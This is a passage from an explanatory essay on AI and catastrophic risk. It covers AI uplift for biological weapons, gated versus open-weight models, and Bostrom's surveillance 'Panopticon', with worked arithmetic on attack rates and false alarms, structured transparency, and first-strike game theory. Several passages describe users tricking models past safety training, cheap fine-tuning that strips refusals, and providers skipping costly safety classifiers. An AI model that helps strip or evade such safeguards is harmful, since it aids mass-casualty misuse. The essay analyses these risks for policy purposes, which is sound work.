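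Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgment of working scientists, not an experimental result. The very low completion rates in the trial are some evidence against it, although the participants had eight weeks and a determined attacker might have years.

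Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. Far fewer people have such training than own a computer, but the number is still very large.

Machines could eventually take over the laboratory work as well. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which used them to assemble DNA correctly. Assembling DNA is one routine step, and people had already equipped the laboratory. If robots like this became common and could do most of the other steps, a user's lack of laboratory skill would no longer offer much protection.

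### Materials and delivery

Advice from an AI, however good, would not supply the enriched uranium for a nuclear bomb. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a bomb could be very simple to make, and that his remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. According to Nielsen, nobody seems to have built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Obtaining the material could remain difficult long after AI had made the earlier steps easier.

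Biological materials are easier to obtain. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, American law did not require these companies to check orders for pathogens. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Governments can make these materials harder to obtain without controlling AI, though they would have to keep up with AI systems that help customers get around the checks.

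Delivery is the step with the least evidence, because nobody can safely test it. Amodei says releasing a biological agent so as to cause the most deaths would still take a very high level of skill. Aum Shinrikyo had sarin and trained scientists, yet its attacks killed far fewer people than it had hoped. But a contagious disease would do much of the spreading by itself, so the difficulty of delivery protects people better against chemical weapons than against pandemics.

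An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 10 percent chance of getting the knowledge right, 10 percent with the plan, 5 percent with the laboratory work, 20 percent with materials and 20 percent with delivery. The chance of succeeding at all five is one in 50,000. An AI that guaranteed the knowledge and the plan would raise it to one in 500. Physical obstacles that would defeat almost any individual may not be enough if everyone has such an AI. If 8,000 would-be attackers each tried once a decade, the AI would raise the rate of successful attacks from about one every 60 years to 1.6 a year.

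### Ability and motive

Amodei's main argument is that the ability to carry out a mass attack and the motive to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill strangers tend to lack the skill and discipline. If so, the risk from lone individuals and small groups is fairly limited for as long as the correlation lasts.

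There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades, and Amodei says the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. They became famous partly because such people are rare.

A superintelligent assistant would break the correlation by giving the ability to people who had only the motive before. Amodei imagines something like technical support, in which the AI helps an average person through a complex process over weeks or months and corrects mistakes. The attack-rate model assumes that people with access are as likely to attack as anyone else, which would then be quite realistic.

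Skeptics said in 2023 that chatbots offered nothing beyond a web search. Amodei replies that a search never provided some key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were already adding to what a search could provide for some steps. Others said that AI could explain the theory but not help someone through the whole process. His reply relies on Anthropic's own measurements, which are harder for outsiders to check, and the laboratory trial supports this objection more than his essay does.

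Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that appeal to many violent people. It might also take months of patience. Amodei accepts all this and would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become possible. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, since motives change, some terrorists plan for years, and someone has to act only once, even if the motive is very rare.

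The point about patience is also likely to weaken over time, because it depends on the AI only giving advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can already run some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models explained to the user how to do it. A person who would never finish a months-long project might still be able to instruct an agent to do the work.

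Amodei is persuasive about the direction of the change but can't say how large it would be, since nobody knows how many people have the motive. Aum's failed biological program also shows that someone with a doctorate and the intent to kill can still fail to cause a catastrophe.

### Obedient machines and dangerous discoveries

Amodei's argument assumes that the AI does what its users want. Public debate about superintelligence has more often been about machines that escape human control, and many people who find that implausible conclude there is little to worry about. Nielsen disagrees. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, whether people or machines.

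He starts from the fact that deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. Nobody could have developed the medicine and electronics without learning much of what leads to the weapons. A superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster. If they include a "recipe for ruin", meaning a black ball that is cheap and easy to make, the machine would help people find it sooner and reduce the skill they needed to use it. Making the machine perfectly obedient wouldn't help, because it would then obey someone who wanted to use the recipe.

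Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen expects this to work only while a few careful companies have the technology, because armies and some open-source developers will not want a model that withholds the truth from them. It is also easier to build a system designed only to understand the world than one that must also respect limits that people disagree about. Refusals can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

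Nielsen concludes that much of the work on keeping AI under control may increase the danger, because it makes AI systems more pleasant and reliable, which makes them sell better and brings superintelligence closer. His example is training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular and helped set off the current AI race. This is the most contentious part of his argument. Even if he is right about ChatGPT, a world with powerful machines that no one could control would face danger from the machines themselves as well as from people using them to cause mass destruction.

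The two writers also worry about somewhat different dangers. Amodei mostly worries that many more people will be able to make weapons that experts can already make, while a recipe for ruin might be entirely new. Both mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might not recognize them, and they could spread unchecked. Many of the scientists working toward them have publicly given up the research, but Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might discover how to make them anyway. A new weapon of this kind would be especially hard to control because governments would not know in advance which materials to restrict.

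Nielsen says the strongest reply to his argument is that institutions adapt. People have dealt with most dangerous inventions by letting them spread and fixing problems as they appeared, and this time they would have superintelligent help. Someone in 5000 BCE might have expected disaster if every person gained a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and governments improved enough to prevent it. Nielsen accepts that this approach will work well in the short term but doubts that it can cope with a sudden jump. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an experienced officer who had taught physics, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

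Nielsen's conclusion holds only if a recipe for ruin exists and superintelligence spreads beyond the people willing to guard it. He admits that nobody knows whether such a recipe exists. Whether superintelligence would spread that far depends heavily on the sense in which it is cheap.

### Cheap to use, cheap to run and cheap to build

Superintelligence could be cheap to use even if it stays expensive to own. Under gated access, the provider keeps the model on its own computers and rents it out. A lower price brings in more users, including more dangerous ones, and lets the dangerous ones attempt misuse more often. But the provider can see what users ask, refuse requests, close accounts and fix a safeguard for everyone at once. According to Último Segundo, Anthropic stopped several attempts in 2026 by scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons.

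Existing safeguards do not reliably keep dangerous information from users. In Zhang's experiment, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. Amodei says that users can trick any model into ignoring its training, which is why Anthropic added a separate system that blocks dangerous answers. That system accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a company competing on price has a reason to go without one.

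A superintelligence that people can run for themselves is much harder to guard. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which take up about one terabyte for the largest open models and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a government can't take them back. It can't even prove to another government that it has deleted its own copies. Stealing the weights of a gated model could have the same effect as releasing them.

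Owners of open models also get weaker safeguards. Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biological requests to its 13 models, and ten of them correctly refused no more than 36 percent. Beam refused about 65 percent. Refusals are useful against casual misuse, but Esvelt's experiment suggests that a determined owner could remove them.

Open models don't seem to be far behind. o3 made news in early 2025 by beating experts at laboratory troubleshooting. By November 2026, every open model in Reflection AI's comparison could beat the expert reference on a similar test, including Kimi K2.6, which already had a successor. The tests are not identical, but for this kind of knowledge the delay was probably less than two years. A society that relied on gated access would have about that long to prepare before open models offered the same knowledge, unless developers stopped releasing their best ones.

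Reflection AI's reason for releasing Beam shows why they might not stop. It judged that the model added no material risk beyond what comparable open models already posed. That may well be true of Beam, but if every developer compares its new model with the last one released, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any release failing the test.

The third possibility is that superintelligence becomes cheap to build. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only one after about ten and a half years. At the faster rate, it would take less than three years. Few trends last that long, and one chip might run into other limits, but the timeline depends heavily on a rate that researchers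 know very poorly. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single home computer, Barnett thinks governments could no longer control AI by controlling chips.

Specialized models might put mass destruction in many hands before general superintelligence does. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which a relatively small model trained on genetic data has already designed new viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers needed a laboratory to make them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited and expects models made for biology to matter more, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. A society could guard every general superintelligence and still overlook a small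 model capable of one dangerous task.

### When a Type-1 vulnerability would open

Cheap intelligence creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if a sufficiently destructive weapon is possible and the people who want to use it can get the materials and do the physical work. If either condition fails, even a world where everyone owns a superintelligence might be safe from lone attackers.

If they loosen, gated access could still prevent disaster, provided it stops nearly all dangerous requests and nobody steals or copies the model. A superintelligence that anyone can run would remove that protection and create a Type-1 vulnerability in the full sense. One that anyone can build would do the same and be harder to prevent, because keeping existing models private would no longer help.

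Present evidence can't show how close the world is to this point. The laboratory trial used 2025 models and gave participants a working laboratory. Nobody has measured how much AI helps a skilled and patient attacker from start to finish, and doing so ethically would be nearly impossible. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. However, agents that could even attempt one are too new for their record to be very reassuring. Trials with today's models also can't show whether a superintelligence would find a recipe for ruin.

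People who imagine a future usually settle some of these questions without noticing. In the 2060 town, every household owns its superintelligent assistant, so no provider can block a dangerous answer. The machine that makes medicines replaces skilled workers and perhaps most of the materials. If it will make anything the assistant designs, every step toward mass destruction becomes easier except delivery, and a contagious disease spreads with little help. To keep the assistants private, the town would have to put its safeguards in the machine.

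## Preventive policing and how it could work or fail

A safeguard inside the town's medicine machine would stop only the weapons people try to make with it. A resident could still buy laboratory equipment elsewhere, or build a second machine without the safeguard. Preventive policing in Bostrom's full sense has to cover every route to mass destruction, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it has to monitor people as well as machines.

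### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a system of this kind and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag encrypts the video and sound and uploads them continuously. AI software then classifies what the wearer is doing, based on hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

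If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who refuses to stop after repeated warnings may be arrested.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized clip, and the authorities get the full feed only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could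 be used.

How well preventive policing worked would depend on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer could tell them apart from legal activity. Someone might assemble an "easy nuke" in minutes, so the software, the officer and the drone would all have to act within that time. A pathogen would take much longer, but on camera the work might look just like vaccine research.

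Police must also stop the attacks that the software detects. If the software detects 99 percent of attacks and the police reach 90 percent of those in time, they stop about 89 percent of all attacks, far below the 99.9 percent or more that the attack model required.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a world population of 8.2 billion, and IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 8.3 billion. The system would therefore cost about $1.15 trillion a year, which is less than 1 percent of world GDP only if GDP is more than about $115 trillion. Recent estimates at market exchange rates are only a little higher, so the claim is narrowly correct.

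The $140 figure is less certain, because Bostrom offers it as a price the system might fall to, not as an estimate. It comes to 1.6 cents an hour, which has to pay for the tag, data transmission, storage, analysis and the police response. Many countries are also far from the world average, and where income is $1,000 per person, $140 would be 14 percent of it.

Bostrom thinks the system could save money overall, since it might nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But those savings would come only if the police used it against ordinary crime. His argument from the vulnerable world hypothesis supports a much narrower power, to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, so a government that justified the cost by pointing to fewer burglaries would already have extended the system well beyond that purpose.

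### What AI reviewers change

Human staff could never watch everyone. A continuous feed of one person runs for 8,760 hours a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,800. Even if each officer could follow ten feeds at once, watching everyone in the world would take about 4 billion officers. Secret police forces have therefore had to choose whom to watch, and AI removes much of that limit.

Bostrom's 2019 sketch relies on people to review whatever the software flags. AI models that can interpret video and hold a conversation could now do much of that review. A model could ask the wearer what is in the flask, compare the answer with purchase records, and call a human officer only if the answer made no sense.

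Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, listed several advantages of automation in a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance. If software screens the data first, no human needs to see most of it. This also makes it less likely that staff will spy on former partners, an abuse common enough at the US National Security Agency to have had its own slang name, "LoveInt". An auditor can examine one program more easily than thousands of officers, and can measure how often it makes mistakes, whereas nobody has comparable figures for how often police officers' suspicions are right.

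Garfinkel also said that outsiders can often inspect a program's source code. This is less helpful with modern AI models, because their behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. A flaw in one widely used model would affect every city using it at once, and a plotter who found a way to trick it could tell others. Human officers can leak secrets, resign or refuse an order to arrest peaceful protesters. Replacing them with software would prevent many small abuses, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to abuse on a very large scale.

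### False alarms

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that the software detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It detects 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it detects. Because plotters are so rare, even a 0.1 percent error rate means that almost everyone flagged is innocent.

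Bostrom thinks that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent to reach that ratio, and police would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

The example understates the problem of false alarms. In the earlier attack model, each would-be attacker acted about once a decade, so only about 800 of the 8,000 might be preparing an attack in a given year. The same error rates would then flag about 10,000 innocent people for every active plotter.

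The example also has the software judge each person only once. If it judged everyone every day, a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would produce 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would set one off every two or three years. To keep the total at 8 million a year, the software could flag an innocent person only once in 365,000 daily judgments.

Even 8 million alarms a day would be manageable. If each took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could review them. The harm depends more on what happens to the people flagged. Being questioned through the tag is a nuisance, but someone arrested by mistake could lose their job, and a police raid could kill someone.

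A second check would help a great deal if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose it cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and still flagged 99 percent of the plotters. Of the original 8 million innocent people, 80,000 would remain, or about ten for every plotter. But if one AI model wrongly flags a harmless flask of yeast, another trained on similar data may well do the same. Each check also misses some plotters, so two checks would miss about 160 instead of 80.

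Nobody knows what the real error rates would be. There would soon be enough false alarms to estimate how often they occur, but real plotters are so rare that there would be little evidence of how many the system missed. Testers could stage fake plots, but only of the kinds they can imagine.

There are fewer false alarms if the authorities watch fewer people. Bostrom suggests replacing privately owned DNA synthesis machines with a service from a few closely monitored companies, and running background checks on staff in some laboratories. Suppose only one person in a thousand had access to the necessary equipment, and every plotter was among them. The original error rates would then produce about one false alarm for each plotter. This system is much better for any weapon that needs scarce equipment, but it offers no protection against a weapon that people can make from glass and batteries.

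### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that if a government waits until it can see a specific danger before building such a system, it could be too late. The system would take many years to build, and there might be only hours or days of warning. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science*, and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction.

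This argument is most convincing for a sudden discovery. AI has so far made biological weapons easier to develop in steps that researchers could partly measure, which gives governments time to respond. However, they may not use that time, and a gradual danger could then leave a society as unprepared as a sudden one. Bostrom thinks that a few ruined cities would create overwhelming support for surveillance, but that the political will may never appear without such clear evidence.

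His compromise is to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, with most of its powers unused. This would be less intrusive, but if the tags store nothing until an emergency, investigators can't look back at preparations that have already taken place. Storing everything in a locked archive would let them look back, but it would also create a complete record of everyone's life that someone may find a way to open. In either case, the system would be untested at full strength.

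Bostrom quotes a warning about this that Julian Sanchez wrote for the Cato Institute in 2013. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom accepts the point and uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that a tyrant could readily use.

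*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, by Alston and Carugati, distinguishes privacy from opacity. Privacy is the protected sphere where people can act outside the state's full view. Opacity is how much actually stays out of view, which depends on technology and individuals as well as institutions. Today, a government that ignored its own privacy laws would still have trouble seeing into every kitchen. A standby system would reduce that opacity even if the laws stayed the same, leaving them as almost the only thing keeping the kitchen private.

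Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a cruder and more dangerous one during a crisis. This is plausible if the safeguards survive the crisis. But a frightened government might take over the careful system, remove its safeguards and have universal surveillance much sooner than if it had started from nothing. Bostrom's main suggestion for safeguards is structured transparency.

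### Structured transparency

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces set rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. With a bomb-sniffing dog, for example, the police learn whether a bag contains a bomb and nothing else about its contents. Garfinkel adds that the owner can see that the police used a dog and can hear whether it barked.

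Most surveillance is much less precise, for three reasons. Anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a video that shows whether a suspect was in a café shows everyone else who was there. And an overseer who checks for misuse usually has to see the same private information, so one more person could misuse it. Trask and colleagues call this last difficulty the recursive oversight problem.

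They divide structured transparency into five parts, which they explain by comparison with sending a letter.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | Digital tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data without reading it | The envelope | Secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, analysis on the user's own device |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work backward from the result to the private data | Leaving out sensitive details | Differential privacy |
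| Input verification | The data come from a trusted source | The signature | Cryptographic signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The processing followed the rules | The wax seal | Audits of data that stay hidden from the auditor |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use without permission | A locked safe | Control shared among several parties |

A simple version of secure multi-party computation needs only addition. Suppose three phone companies want to know how many calls they handled in total, but none will reveal its own number. A company that handled 7 calls splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends each part to a different computer. The other two companies do the same. Each computer adds up the parts it receives, and adding the three sums gives the total number of calls. Nobody can recover one company's number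 without its parts from all three computers.

More elaborate methods can search records. Garfinkel gives the example of a person who robs three banks. To find which phones were near all three, police have traditionally collected tens of thousands of people's records from nearby cell towers. A 2014 paper showed how police could learn only the names that appear in the records from all three places. Garfinkel also mentions a way to find mismatches between companies' private accounts without collecting the accounts, which he believes the Estonian government has used to detect tax fraud.

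Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", applies the idea to plots such as bombings and bioterrorism in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). In his design, AI software inside a secure boundary has access to rich sources of data. It can follow any clue but report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions, each about a particular case. Strong evidence of a serious threat gives them access to more information, much as it might lead a court to issue a subpoena.

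Drexler suggests other controls that could strengthen this design. Records could be sealed after a set time, and sensitive actions could require digital keys from several independent parties. Overseers could withdraw access from an agency that abused it.

Such a system could hide from other people nearly everything about a person who never set off an alarm, but the software would still examine everyone. Drexler says his design would reliably prevent mass surveillance, which is true only if surveillance means observation by humans. Someone who objects to any machine analyzing their conversations would find the design almost as intrusive as the Panopticon.

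When the alarm goes off, the system has to reveal who the person is and enough evidence for someone to act. With the error rates above, that would expose 8 million innocent people. They might also find it hard to defend themselves, because Drexler would let the software report a threat without disclosing all the clues behind it. If the cap on questions let investigators examine only 800,000 cases a year and the software flagged 8 million, they would have to ignore nine out of ten.

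Nobody has shown that the privacy tools could work on this scale. Trask and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and that secure multi-party computation needs many more messages between computers. At 1.6 cents an hour, neither seems likely to be affordable for continuous video of 8 billion people. It would be cheaper for the tag to analyze the video itself and send only alarms, but the wearer might tamper with it. Differential privacy offers little help because it hides each individual's contribution to a result, and the police need to find individuals.

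Cryptography could help solve the recursive oversight problem of who watches the watchers. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. A police force could use them to prove that it was still following a publicly approved rule without publishing details that would help criminals evade detection.

But a proof that the police are following a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Trask and colleagues warn that the people who design an information system may have very different ideals from the people who live under it. If the government and every key-holder agreed to count attending a protest as suspicious, the cryptography would enforce the new rule as reliably as the old one. Structured transparency therefore protects much better against a rogue officer than against a whole government that has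 turned bad.

*Defense favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches for near-term AI, suggests that people could share sensitive information with a sufficiently secure AI intermediary without fear of wider disclosure. An AI reviewer might look at a feed, answer one question and then delete everything it had seen, which no human reviewer can do. The public would still need some way to confirm the deletion.

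In 1998, David Brin made a very different proposal, which was to let everyone watch everyone else, including the people in charge. The online essay *The Transparent Society* summarizes and defends this idea. It would make secret abuse by officials much harder, but an ordinary person who saw an abuse might have no power to stop it. It would also work poorly in a world where weapons are easy to make, because anyone who could watch a weapon-maker could learn how to make the weapon.

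### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen regards Bostrom's Panopticon as an extreme solution and suspects there are others. But he also thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could increase liberty. He calls his goal provably beneficial surveillance, a system with very strong guarantees that it will suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. They would keep many kinds of privacy and could still develop most science and technology.

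Nielsen uses "provable" to mean backed by mathematical proofs where they are possible and by very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. The whole system can't be proved safe, because no proof can establish how officials will behave. For example, a proof might show that a program reports only certain facts, while an independent inspector checks that the authorities haven't installed a second program.

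Nielsen offers preventive policing as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-intentioned people built every superintelligence. A good surveillance system could also catch people building dangerous superintelligences. He thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing, and more naturally preventive.

He is somewhat encouraged because he thinks technology companies and the National Security Agency have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, given how much they know. Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He doesn't consider these organizations models to copy, but he wants to know why they haven't done more harm. One likely reason is that Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can leave. A universal police system would have neither limit, so Apple's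 record is weak evidence that such a system would be safe.

More usefully, Nielsen observes that designers have barely tried to do better. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have seldom divided the work among groups with different motives and have often faced no effective competition. He sees fixing these problems as an obvious place to start. Even if surveillance tends toward monopoly, as he argues, a single agency could collect the data while rival teams competed to find errors and abuses.

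Nielsen has set a goal but has not yet described a system that meets it. He leaves the details for later, including the definition of "beneficial", so we can't yet say exactly what the system would hide or reveal. It would at least have to expose people preparing a catastrophe, and it would have the same problem with false alarms as any other detector. A guarantee that the system protects liberty would also need to include a limit on how many innocent people it may investigate.

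### Whether surveillance creates attackers

Ćirković fears that preventive policing could create the people it is supposed to stop. His Ye Wenjie effect implies that totalitarianism produces part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, stronger surveillance could start a vicious circle in which society slowly becomes more totalitarian, more people come to hate it enough to want it destroyed, and the authorities respond with even more surveillance.

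His evidence is a novel and a body of theory about totalitarian societies. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The story is believable, but it can't show how common such people are. Her main collaborator in the novel is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. The best-known real cases don't fit the pattern well either. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski lived in the United States. These few examples can't disprove the effect, since totalitarian states may hide or suppress similar cases, but they suggest that many would-be attackers have other motives.

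In the attack model, surveillance that stops half of all attacks does no good once it has doubled the number of attackers. If it stops 99 percent, the number would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. Ćirković's vicious circle is therefore a serious objection to oppressive surveillance that works badly. It is much less of a problem for a system that works nearly perfectly, although the interception rate would have to rise as the number of attackers grew to keep the risk at the same level.

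The novel also suggests a danger from insiders, which this arithmetic leaves out. Ye Wenjie can contact the aliens because the military has recruited her to work at a secret radio base. An oppressive system would need engineers and officers who know its weaknesses well, and it might turn some of them against it. One of them could switch off the monitoring for everyone, which would do far more damage than one more attacker outside the system.

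Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but he wants governments to try less dangerous measures first.

### Whether surveillance entrenches autocrats

The Panopticon could work much better for an autocrat looking for dissidents than for a government looking for terrorists. Dissidents are far more common than people plotting mass destruction, so a much smaller share of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of a country's 100 million people oppose the government, and that its software has the same error rates as before. It would correctly flag 990,000 opponents and wrongly flag 99,000 other people, so ten out of every eleven flags would be correct, compared with about one in a thousand for terrorist plots. An autocrat may also care much less about punishing innocent people.

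Switching from one use to the other might require only new software. In 2018, Garfinkel pointed to Chinese provinces where cameras recognized jaywalkers and fined them automatically. He did not think this was very significant in itself, but worried that a few more decades of development could lead to much more invasive control.

In a note, Bostrom considers a darker possibility, in which rulers with robot workers and an AI police force no longer need their populations and kill large parts of them. He thinks the incentive would often be weak, since such a ruler could stay in power without mass killing and would be rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living. This offers little comfort to people who value political freedom, because they still could not remove the ruler.

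Bostrom's final reply is that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats. That depends on how bad the threats are. Civilization might recover from a disaster that only just met his threshold for devastation, but a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, and he counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Even a small added chance of permanent tyranny could therefore outweigh a larger reduction in the risk of a disaster that civilization would survive. The case for the Panopticon is much stronger if the weapon could kill everyone.

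## Why policing may also need global governance

Even a government that ran the High-tech Panopticon perfectly would catch attackers only inside its own borders. A pathogen released abroad could still kill people at home. The system would also not restrain other governments, which usually have far more destructive power than any individual. Bostrom argues that closing these two gaps requires global governance.

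### The country that declines to police

Bostrom considers a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious release could kill billions of people. He says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack near-perfect protection against misuse. Even if the state had an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy, he says it would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but much more dangerous to the rest of the world.

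A single country that doesn't intercept attacks can greatly raise the risk for the whole world. In the attack model's worked example, there were 0.8 successful attacks a year worldwide without interception, and stopping 99.9 percent of them cut the risk of a successful attack over a century to about 8 percent. Suppose every country achieves that rate except one with 1 percent of the world's population, which intercepts nothing. If would-be attackers are equally common everywhere, that country produces 0.008 successful attacks a year, about ten times as many as the rest of the world combined, and the risk over a century rises to almost 60 percent. Even a holdout with only 8 million people would nearly double the 8 percent risk.

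Attackers could move to a country with weaker policing. Bostrom points out that background checks on laboratory staff already have this weakness. Nobody coordinates them globally, so a dangerous person can look for a country with laxer rules.

A holdout matters less if each bomb can destroy only one city. Border checks would stop some of the bombs, and civilization could survive a few that got through.

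Better policing at home might make wars worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Surveillance could also help, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify. But he thinks the overall effect could well be harmful unless states also have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

### "Safe first strike" as a game

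In "safe first strike", two nuclear powers can each destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, and neither can detect a launch in time to respond. A simple game shows why this is dangerous. The payoffs are illustrative, not Bostrom's. Peace is worth 0 to each country, and more negative numbers mean more destruction.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −10 |
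| **A strikes** | A: −10, B: −100 | A: −60, B: −60 |

Both countries prefer peace to any kind of war, so neither would attack if it were certain that the other would wait. But suppose A's government thinks B will strike with probability q. Waiting then gives A an average payoff of −100q, and striking gives it −10(1 − q) − 60q, or −10 − 50q. Striking is better whenever q is above 20 percent.

A and B can go to war even if neither wants to. A's leaders may believe that B has no wish to attack and still worry, because B's leaders are making the same calculation about A. If A's leaders think B puts the chance of an attack by A above 20 percent, they should expect B to strike, and so they should strike first.

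Secure retaliation removes the incentive to strike first. Suppose each country has submarines that would survive an attack and hit back. A country that strikes while its rival waits now loses 90 instead of 10, and each loses 100 if both strike. If q is the probability that the rival strikes, striking has an expected payoff of −90 − 10q, which is never better than waiting, however likely an attack seems.

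According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had reached roughly this position by the mid-1960s, and that before then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first. But the position may have been less secure than it looked. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for part of the Cold War the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

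AI could make retaliation less secure again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could locate nuclear submarines, creating a "transparent ocean", and find mobile missile launchers on land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, adds missile defense as another threat to retaliation. A country with an effective shield could attack without having to destroy all of its enemy's weapons. A leading power that expected its rivals to build such shields might attack while it still had the advantage.

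The game gets worse if conquest becomes profitable. Bostrom imagines new manufacturing or energy technology that makes raw materials much more valuable. Suppose this raises the payoff from −10 to 20 for a country that strikes while its rival waits. Striking is now better whatever the rival does, so both countries strike and each gets −60. Hotlines and goodwill can help in the original game because each government only needs confidence that the other will wait. In this version, a government would do better to attack even a rival it fully trusted, so preventing war requires someone to change the payoffs or take away the weapons.

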